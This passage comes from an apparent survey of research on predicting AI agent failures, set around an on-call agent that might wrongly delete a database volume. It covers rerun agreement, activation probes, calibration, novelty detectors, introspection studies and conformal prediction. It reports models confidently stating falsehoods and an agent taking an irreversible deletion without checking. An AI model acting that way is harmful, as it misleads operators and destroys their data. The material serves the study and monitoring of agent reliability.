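A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A program that scores every run by its task's failure rate, ignoring what the agent did, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task.

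The same pattern appeared in 80,036 runs by three coding agents. A predictor that used only how often the same model failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.95. One that used the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 over all runs, but 0.54 among runs of the same model on the same task. This within-task AUROC was 0.65 after twenty turns. Early monitors, including activation probes, were consistently weak by this measure. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

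Mammen and colleagues ran each task once, so their results can't show whether the probe detects failing runs or hard tasks. Recognising hard tasks is enough if the shop's engineer wants to know which incidents to take over at the start, but deciding whether to stop a run before it deletes the volume requires information about that run. A probe that has learned which familiar tasks are hard may also be of little use on an unfamiliar one.

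### When every run makes the same mistake

Agreement has a ceiling that more reruns cannot raise. Suppose that on a share $t$ of incidents, every run makes the same mistake. These incidents always pass the test of agreement, so

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{all agree}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong and all agree})}{\Pr(\text{all agree})} \ge t.$$

If $t$ is 5%, unanimous agreement can justify a confidence of at most 0.95, however many reruns the agent makes. That would be enough for the shop if it has a fresh snapshot, since the threshold is then 0.9, but not if it doesn't have one.

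The real share may well be higher. In Mehta's question-answering study, the models were consistent and wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions, although some of those answers were correct and the marking program wrongly rejected them. Consistent wrong answers made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's. Claude was the more consistent model, so its repeated runs produced less disagreement that could reveal errors.

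The problem is clearer in coding agents. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, March 2026), GPT-5 attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time and every patch failed. The failed patches for a task resembled one another much more than they resembled patches for other tasks, which Mehta takes as a sign that the agent repeats one misreading. The comparison is weak because any two patches for the same bug are likely to touch the same code. Bouchard and Chauhan's data also suggest that failures only partly coincide. Their judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded and 40% of pairs where both failed.

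Using different models reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Taxi* (2026), agents built on four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether 2,737 software security warnings were genuine. All four were wrong about the same 574 warnings, whereas about 120 shared errors would be expected if the agents' errors were independent. One software project accounted for nearly half of the shared errors, but excluding it still left 309, compared with an expected 65.

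In the shop, if the model tends to treat a running copy as a complete one, it will propose the deletion in every run, and the runs will agree only because of that tendency.

### Actions that an agent cannot repeat

Measuring agreement also requires every run to start from the same state. Mehta's question-answering agents only read from a fixed collection of documents, and each coding run started with a fresh copy of the software. Mehta notes that a database modified by earlier runs would break the assumption that runs are independent. On the shop's live system, the first run would delete the volume, so the second would investigate a different incident.

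One way around this is to rerun the agent in a simulator or on a replica of the system. The replica has to reproduce the fault, including details nobody has noticed yet, such as the second copy having stopped receiving updates. If the operator builds the replica from a complete, recent snapshot of the data, that snapshot also makes the deletion recoverable, which lowers the confidence threshold from 0.999 to 0.9 even before the agent is rerun.

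The alternative is to stop each run at the plan and compare the agents' proposals. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a narrow version with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks. At each of 647 decision points in the recorded runs, they asked the model for the next action five more times without executing its answers. The best AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.65 for complete reruns. With 12 successes among 50 tasks, neither figure is clearly better than chance. In Mehta's question-answering study, agreement on the second action predicted the final result with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60.

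A more promising version for infrastructure, which none of these studies tested, would let each run finish its read-only investigation and stop before its first change. The agent could then gather all its evidence without affecting the live system.

Token probabilities and activations need no reruns, but it also matters when in the run they are measured. Bouchard and Chauhan scored completed runs, and Zhang and colleagues' features include the last step. *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues did not test early prediction, and concludes from its own experiments on long research tasks that uncertainty early in a run cannot predict failure. A program can compute any of these scores just before the deletion, but the scores' accuracy at that point needs a separate test.

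### Cost and access

The methods differ in what they require from whoever supplies the model:

| Method | Access needed | Extra computing per task | Past runs with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token in an action | Almost none | Needed to choose how to combine turns |
| 48 features of the run | Token probabilities for the whole run | Almost none | A few hundred |
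| Activation probe | The network's internal activations | Under 0.05 milliseconds per action | Hundreds, for each model |
| Agreement between runs | Text output only | Three or more complete runs | None to rank cases, some to calibrate |
| Self-assessment | Text output only | One more call to the model | None to rank cases, some to calibrate |

Companies that rent a closed model usually can't read its activations, so activation probes are mainly an option for the model's developer or for companies that run an open model themselves. Even then, standard serving software discards activations to save memory, so Mammen and colleagues had to replay their recorded runs to recover them. Token probabilities can also be hard to get. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write each action as plain text because the usual tool-calling interfaces don't reliably supply probabilities for the call.

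Measuring agreement between runs works with any model but costs the most. Three reruns roughly quadruple the cost of a task, while the judge adds about 0.2 cents. In Mehta's question-answering study, three runs cost between 3 and 15 cents per question. An infrastructure investigation is longer, but even at several dollars a run, three reruns would cost less than the shop's 50-dollar call to an engineer.

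The number of reruns also limits how finely the score can distinguish cases. With three reruns, the equivalence rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Every unanimous case gets the same score, so an operator can't use the score to separate repairs that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 99.9% likely.

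## Experiments on whether models recognise unfamiliar material

An agent that proposes the same wrong repair in every run would be less dangerous if it could recognise that the incident was unlike anything in its training data, because it could then call the engineer even when its runs agreed. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models often have internal signals that separate familiar from unfamiliar material, but that their answers reflect these signals poorly. Most of the evidence concerns missing facts and strange text. Much less of it concerns new faults whose symptoms look familiar, which may be the most dangerous case for an agent on call.

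### Stand-ins for the training data

The direct way to test recognition would be to search a model's training data and see what is missing. The developers of the leading models don't publish that data, so researchers use material that a model has probably never seen. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared places from popular fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, with places the researchers had made up, such as Norminsk. Neither place exists, but a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom many times.

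In one experiment, researchers gave 21 open models a list of 100 fictional or made-up statements to treat as true, then asked about real facts. After the made-up statements, the models often rejected more than half of the real facts they had accepted before. They generally rejected fewer after the fictional statements. This suggests that familiarity affects how models behave, but the experiment didn't test whether they could report that something was unfamiliar.

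Different stand-ins test different senses of "outside the training distribution":

| Stand-in | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | A missing fact | The model may have read the fact without retaining it |
| Events after the training cutoff | A missing fact | Cutoff dates are often approximate |
| Invented people, places and terms | A missing fact, sometimes in unfamiliar text | A refusal may come from general caution |
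| Values removed from a document | Whether the model notices missing evidence | The gap is in the document, not in the training data |
| Harmful prompts and foreign languages | Unfamiliar text | Topic or tone may give them away |
| Computer systems changed without notice | A new system, or one that doesn't match expectations | The change often causes an error message |

Uncertain training cutoff dates can make it hard to tell whether material is new to a model. *Re-Search* (2026) lists cutoff dates for six models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the company's summary of its training data suggests a cutoff of about May 2025, but an outside audit of the model's behaviour estimated July. An event from June 2025 may or may not be new to that model, so a correct answer about it is hard to interpret. The developer of Qwen3.6-35B reported no date.

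None of these studies used a company's private system, which would be the best stand-in for on-call work because no outside model should have been trained on information about it.

### Missing facts and the words "I don't know"

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model answered a question about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of a model's answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown.

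A fact counts as "unknown" here if the model couldn't produce it, even if it was in the training data. Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so the training data may have included many of these facts without the models retaining them. An operator would see little difference between a fact that was missing from the training data and one the model didn't retain.

Aijaz and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of three of the models, taken at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. The probes separated known facts from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60, so the probes were using more than these two cues. But the models rarely expressed doubt about the unknown facts. The table gives the share of these facts on which each model hedged, for example by answering "I don't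 know".

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Hedged in Arabic | Hedged in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.89 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | No probe | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | No probe | 15.7% | 9.6% |

Even these rates overstate how often a model hedges, because a fact counts as hedged if any one of its eight answers hedges. When each answer to all the Arabic questions is counted separately, Gemma-4-12B declined 1.1% of the time and gave a confident wrong answer 90.3% of the time.

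A probe learns from labelled examples which pattern of activations goes with a wrong answer, but the model's own training may not have connected that pattern to the words "I don't know". This could explain the gap between the probe and the answer. Llama's figures suggest that the connection is weak. It hedged ten times as often in Arabic as in English, counting only facts it couldn't produce in the language being tested. The difference must come largely from how the model has learned to answer in each language.

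Some models reasoned for longer when they didn't know a fact. With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-12B wrote an average of 1,062 tokens before answering an unknown question in Arabic and 561 before answering a known one. The averages for gpt-oss-120B were 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6 showed no such difference. The extra reasoning rarely helped, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning about unknown facts came before a wrong answer. But an operator can see how long a model reasons, and for some models, unusually long reasoning about a simple fact might be a better warning than anything in the answer.

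The probe results come from favourable conditions. Aijaz and colleagues trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of known facts and facts the model had got wrong all eight times, and left out the facts in between. All the questions came from one encyclopaedia. The AUROC was lowest for the largest of the three models, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

They also simulated a gate that cut Gemma-4-12B's confident wrong answers from 90.3% to 1.6%, with little loss of accuracy. The gate lets a question through only if the model's first trial answer matches the answer key. It can therefore help someone map which known facts a model lacks, but operators can't use it during a live incident because nobody has an answer key.

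Asking a second model wouldn't supply many of the missing facts, because a model from another family usually didn't know them either. One model's list of unknown facts predicted another's with a precision of 0.76 to 0.99, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming the second model knew nothing. The agent has to look up or ask about facts specific to one company, such as which copy the shop's backup reads from.

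### Where hedging comes from

In April 2026, *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues) tested whether base models learn to express any internal signal of surprise simply by predicting text. It measures this surprise by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised sequence probability from the last section. A perplexity of 31 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about one in 31.

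Chen and colleagues trained a model with 318 million parameters entirely on Classical Chinese. They measured its perplexity on 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that combined a real event with an invented act. In one of the combined descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying.

The average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for the combinations. But the model used phrases of doubt less often when questions were unfamiliar, in 3.5% of its responses compared with 8.3% for familiar questions. That difference is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. A plausible explanation is that the model learned these phrases as a courtesy, since officials in classical texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not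 know" and then give a detailed answer.

The researchers repeated the tests on English and Japanese models, for a total of eight models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of them. None of the eight expressed doubt in a way that tracked what it didn't know.

This may not carry over to the assistants that run agents. Developers train those assistants further, with examples and human ratings that can reward an honest "I don't know". Chen and colleagues' models had no such training and were tiny by current standards. The experiment does support the view that hedging has to be taught, because predicting text teaches only the conventions of the text. A taught habit can easily be stronger in one language than in another, as Aijaz and colleagues found.

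### How often trained assistants decline

In August 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu put 3,000 questions to 14 assistants, including several closed models (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*). A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places and concepts, a quarter about events after the training cutoff, and a quarter about obscure facts. The remaining quarter asked for a value that the researchers had removed from an accompanying document. The models had no tools, and reasoning was turned off.

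The table shows how often six of the models declined or hedged, how often they stated something false without qualification, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answers they gave.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Stated a falsehood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 0.42 |
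| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |

Assistants can learn to decline, but they differ greatly in how often they do. An assistant that declines often is not necessarily well calibrated. Haiku 4.5 declined more often than Sonnet 5, but its stated confidence in the answers it gave was much less reliable. An operator who wants to rely on stated confidence would probably prefer Sonnet 5, despite its higher rate of falsehoods.

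The percentages are inexact because the program that sorted the answers missed many hedges. Two people checked a sample of 560 answers and found that the program had understated the rate of declining or hedging by about 14 points on average. The error was about 12 points smaller for Claude models, so the table exaggerates their lead. However, the error is too small to explain the 58-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

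A more basic problem is that a model could do well on most of these questions by declining every one. Ruling that out requires matched questions that the model can answer, and Şenol and colleagues had these only for the missing values. They put the value back into the document and asked again. In 95.8% of 3,624 pairs, the model declined or hedged when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was there. This is encouraging for infrastructure agents, which often have to notice that a log or metric doesn't contain what they need.

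How well a model noticed gaps in a document didn't predict how well it noticed gaps in its learned knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first overall on invented entities but eleventh on missing values, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on missing values. This may be partly because most models did so well on missing values that their scores were close. Still, checking that an agent reports missing metrics doesn't show that it will also admit to not knowing a vendor's error code.

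The 14 models don't include the strongest ones of December 2026, partly because Şenol and colleagues excluded any model whose reasoning they couldn't switch off. Developers' own system cards provide some evidence on stronger models, but it is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time on a set of multilingual facts.

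But later models are not always more cautious. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. That trade-off may suit someone looking up a date, but not an operator whose threshold is 0.999. The gap between internal uncertainty and stated confidence has not disappeared in larger models either. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

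### Detectors outside the model

If a model's words are unreliable, an operator can have a separate program score the text instead. The simplest detector computes the text's perplexity and raises an alarm when it is high. The hexadecimal errors from the shop's storage driver would probably trigger the alarm.

A well-known weakness of the method is that unfamiliar data can receive a high likelihood. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

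A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that the coin had changed, because ordinary runs contain about ten tails. Similarly, if the shop's logging program got stuck and wrote the same healthy line over and over, each line would be easy to predict from the one before, so perplexity would fall even though the logs had become useless.

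Chen and colleagues' figures show the same problem in text. Their model's average perplexity was 75 on invented history and 229 on a varied set of ordinary classical prompts, so a detector with a single threshold would have flagged much of the ordinary material before it flagged the inventions. The researchers could use perplexity to identify the inventions only when they compared them with accounts of real events written in the same style. One remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second model, which cancels some of the effect of style. Another is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

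Other detectors measure how far a text is from typical examples. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers $x$, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. If $\mu$ is the average of the typical examples and $\Sigma$ describes how their numbers vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ makes a large difference to the distance. Suppose the shop tracks customer requests and processor load, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. On a busy evening, both are two standard deviations above average. During a fault, requests are two standard deviations above average and load is two below. Both situations are an ordinary (Euclidean) distance of 2.8 from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the busy evening and 8.9 for the fault.

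In *Trust the Typical* (February 2026), Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues used this idea to detect harmful prompts without training on any examples of harm. On 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for ordinary distance. Their full detector embeds each text with three models, measures the text's position relative to its nearest neighbours, and compares the results with those for safe prompts. When they set it to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%.

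These results are impressive, and the detector also worked in more than 14 languages after training only on English. But offensive posts differ from requests for help in topic and tone, whereas text from a new storage fault may closely resemble text from an old one. Some of the detector's measurements also depend on the other new texts in the batch, which suits a busy chat service better than a single incident. If new faults are rare, most alarms would be false even with a 2% false alarm rate.

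*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, June 2026) describes a system that uses a detector of this kind to decide how a model responds. The system keeps a memory of concepts that a user has taught it, and the detector gives each question a novelty score based on how closely it resembles anything in that memory. Below 0.35, the model answers from memory. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it hedges. Above 0.65, it says that the concept is new and asks the user to explain it.

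Mouchon compared three ways of separating 15 taught concepts from 15 untaught ones, and repeated the test with eight random draws:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate detector | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.618 |
| Model's token probability for "yes, I know" | 0.292 |

By the last measure, the model tended to be more confident about the untaught concepts. Mouchon attributes this to the model claiming to know invented things as confidently as real ones. The comparison favours the detector, though, because "known" means "stored in the system's memory", which the detector reads directly. The untaught concepts may still have been in the model's training data. With so few concepts, the result is best read as a demonstration that a separate check can control what a model says.

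A similar detector could help the shop if it compared each new incident with a collection of past ones. The operator would know exactly what was in the collection, which isn't true of a language model's training data. The detector's scale would need careful calibration. In Mouchon's system, even unrelated items had a raw similarity of about 0.72. Before Mouchon corrected for this, a new image scored only 0.39 for novelty, and the model began to invent things about it.

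### Introspection and recognising one's own text

A separate detector would be less necessary if a model could report on its own internal signals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model beforehand that this might happen, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

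At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported it before it had influenced anything they had written, so in those cases they can't have inferred it from their own output. This is evidence that the models have some access to their internal states, but Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable. A researcher chose the concepts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can notice that a situation is unfamiliar.

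*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, May 2026) used entropy to measure how certain models' predictions were as they read different texts. Five open models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the other four models. Each model's predictions were most certain when it read its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

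G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted. Artificially changing this signal also changed the certainty of the model's predictions, so the model uses the signal. They also found that models could report, when asked, that someone else had written part of their reply. This ability depended on a different mechanism, which became active only just before the model answered the question.

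Recognising text it didn't write is of little use in itself to the shop's agent, because the agent wrote none of the logs, whether the fault is old or new. The surprise signal is more promising, because a program with access to activations could in principle monitor it and raise an alarm when the logs differ from what the agent expected. Asking the agent whether it is surprised may not work as well, if its answers come from a separate mechanism. Neither study tested unfamiliar faults or checked whether surprise predicts an agent's mistakes.

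### Familiar tasks on changed systems

Most experiments so far have used questions and short texts. In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues came closer to on-call work in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, giving agents command-line tasks on systems that had changed without notice. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and changed something that its solution relied on. For example, a solution might save a file in a directory that the agent assumes it can write to. The changed version makes that directory read-only but keeps the same instructions and test of success.

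On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven agents fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5 read through the recorded runs and judged whether each agent had recognised the change, worked out its cause, and revised its approach:

| Agent | Success, original | Success, changed | Recognised | Found the cause | Revised approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
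| Grok-4.20 | 72% | 36% | 80% | 55% | 47% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised the changes equally often, but Grok much more often failed to act on them. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty was in discovering and understanding the change. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once and also used it as the judge.

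In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what agents see and what they use. They placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. On one benchmark, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. Not every unused solution is a failure, since an agent might have a good reason to leave a suspicious file alone. But an agent that overlooks a complete solution could also overlook a date showing that the second copy of the database is a week old.

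The newest models may cope better with unfamiliar material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, as calling the model a meaningful step change in solving novel environments. Skill at solving new problems reduces mistakes, but it is different from recognising which problems are new.

Singh and colleagues didn't record the agents' confidence, so it's unclear whether confidence fell when the system changed. The changes were also relatively easy to notice. The researchers chose each one to break the original solution, and the agents ran into the changed component in at least 90% of runs. An agent gets an error message when a command fails because a directory is read-only, but a stale second copy of the shop's database would produce no error.

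### Familiar words for a new fault

The evidence is therefore very uneven across the four senses of "outside the training distribution". Researchers have tested missing facts on a large scale. They have good detectors for unfamiliar text, but have tested these mostly on harmful prompts rather than on logs. A few experiments use environments that don't match the agent's expectations. The mismatch in these is usually apparent, and none of those covered here uses a production system that is labelled "test" but otherwise behaves normally.

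The least tested case is a new fault described in familiar words. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' history experiment, where a familiar person in an unfamiliar act produced the highest perplexity. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that models can react to a new combination of familiar parts. But in that experiment the new combination was visible in the text. In the shop, "one copy crashes, the other is running" is an ordinary combination, and it reads the same whether the running copy is complete or a week behind.

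An agent can only distinguish incidents that look the same by making another observation. A useful experiment would therefore give agents pairs of incidents with identical alarms and logs but different causes, along with one read-only query that tells them apart. It would record how confident the agent was before running the query, and how often it deleted the volume without running the query first.

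## Experiments that train, recalibrate or prompt models to report uncertainty and ask for help

If an agent would delete the volume without checking the second copy, its developer can train it to report its confidence honestly. An operator can correct its reports using past outcomes, or instruct it to ask questions and to decline when unsure. In experiments up to the autumn of 2026, each method helped on tasks similar to those used to develop it. On unfamiliar tasks the gains usually shrank, and calibration declined more than ranking did.

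### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) provided early evidence that post-training harms calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) summarises the early finding as a collapse, in which training on human ratings concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers.

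Post-training still worsens calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by about five points, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The rise was smallest in Llama 3.1 70B (0.06 to 0.11) and largest in Gemma 3 4B (0.06 to 0.42).

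The model's overconfidence depends partly on who appears to have given the answer. When the researchers presented the same answer as the model's own instead of the user's, its confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked. An operator could therefore present an agent's plan to the model as a colleague's proposal. Attributing answers to the user improved calibration in the experiment, but the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost any drop in confidence would have helped. The result doesn't show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

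Another cause is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards those of its answers that earn a higher reward. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and each is right that often. If it picks answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correctness alone therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

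In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence on competition problems grew. They also offer a proof that such training must end with the model putting all its probability on one response. The proof seems too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward, although nothing in the reward discourages the model from settling on one.

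This overconfidence carries over to new domains. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with a reward for correctness. The model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On six unfamiliar question sets it answered 54% correctly, with an ECE of 0.46 and the same AUROC. In both cases the ECE equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer.

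### Platt scaling

The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers. John Platt proposed a standard method in 1999. It converts a raw confidence $r$ to log-odds, applies a straight line, and converts the result back:

$$c = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{r}{1-r} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

One chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past outcomes. For the ten invented diagnoses from the first section, the best fit is $a \approx 2.05$ and $b \approx -3.13$. This turns a reported 0.9 into 0.8 and a reported 0.7 into 0.2, which match the shares of diagnoses that were right at those levels. The curve also adjusts confidence levels the agent hasn't reported before, so 0.8 becomes 0.43.

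Extrapolating the same curve to the top of the scale is dangerous. A raw report of 0.995 becomes 0.9996, which would exceed the shop's threshold of 0.999 for deleting the volume. But the curve comes from ten diagnoses, none rated above 0.9, and one of the five rated 0.9 was wrong.

Like the relabelling in the first section, Platt scaling with a positive $a$ can't improve the ranking of cases. A higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score, so the AUROC doesn't change. A negative $a$ reverses the ranking, which would turn Llama's AUROC of 0.29 on household tasks into 0.71.

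The correction also depends on how often the agent succeeded in the past. Half of the ten diagnoses were right. Suppose the agent now meets harder incidents and is right in only one case out of five, but still gives a confidence of 0.9 to four fifths of its correct diagnoses and one fifth of its wrong ones. Among 100 new diagnoses, 16 correct and 16 wrong ones would receive 0.9. Their corrected confidence would still be 0.8, although only half of them would be right.

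An operator who knew the new success rate could correct this by lowering $b$. But nobody knows the success rate on a new kind of incident until the outcomes are known, and the scores for right and wrong diagnoses may also have changed.

Damani and colleagues tested a more powerful method related to Platt scaling, in which a second language model is trained to estimate whether the first one's answers are right. Its ECE rose from 0.07 on HotpotQA to 0.24 on the six unfamiliar datasets, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The ECE of a linear probe on the first model's activations rose from 0.10 to 0.38. On the unfamiliar datasets, both methods still had a lower ECE than the uncorrected model's 0.46, but most of the probe's improvement had disappeared.

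### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence figure with a set of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. An operator could apply it to diagnoses as follows:

1. Collect past incidents with known causes that played no part in training the agent.
2. For each incident, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the true cause. High scores mean that the agent was surprised.
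3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. With $n$ incidents, sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff.
4. For a new incident, include every cause whose score is at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the shop has 19 past incidents and accepts a miss rate of 10%. The cutoff is the 18th smallest score, say 0.85, so the set contains every cause with a probability of at least 0.15. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.55 to a corrupt volume, 0.25 to a full disk and 0.12 to a network fault, the set contains the corrupt volume and the full disk.

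The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{the true cause is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The 90% guarantee requires the old and new incidents to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new incident's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among all the scores. Eighteen of those positions fall within the cutoff, which gives 90%. The guarantee holds even if the agent's probabilities are poor, although the sets will then be large.

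A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 past incidents. With fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the set has to include everything. This is less than the 3,000 flawless trials in the theory section because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the possible collections of past incidents, so an organisation with an unlucky collection may have a higher miss rate.

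*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) suggests letting a security agent act when the set contains one cause and calling the engineer otherwise, but warns that the size of a set doesn't measure the chance that it misses the true cause. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents produce a set with one cause. A 90% guarantee allows ten misses across the 100 incidents, and all ten could be among those 40. The agent would then be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it acts.

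The same work extends coverage to whole trajectories by requiring the set at every step to contain the right answer. A simple way to guarantee this is to divide the permitted miss rate among the steps. With 20 steps and a total miss rate of 10%, each step may miss 0.5% of the time. This requires at least 199 past runs and produces larger sets.

### When cases stop being exchangeable

Past and future incidents stop being exchangeable once the agent's actions affect which incidents follow. If the shop's agent restarts programs at the first sign of trouble, some routine faults will never develop into alarms, and the remaining incidents will be harder than those used to set the cutoff. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies this problem in motion planning, where others react to a controller that acts on conformal predictions. Its remedy is to collect new data with the controller running,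 recalibrate, and repeat until the results settle.

Seeing other agents' answers can break the guarantee too. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models that answered alone, then showed them other agents' answers. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The questions were the same, and only the way the models scored the possible answers had changed. The same could happen to an on-call agent when it reads a colleague's note that the volume "looks corrupt".

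A new kind of incident is a worse problem. If a fifth of next month's incidents have a cause that the agent never includes in its sets, coverage falls from 90% to 72%, and the sets may still look normal.

Some variants are designed for such shifts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, and reports better coverage than the standard method across subjects in MMLU. The weighting presumably helps less when no past question resembles the new one. It also can't correct the harm caused by other agents' answers, because the questions in that case were identical.

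Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted miss rate after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

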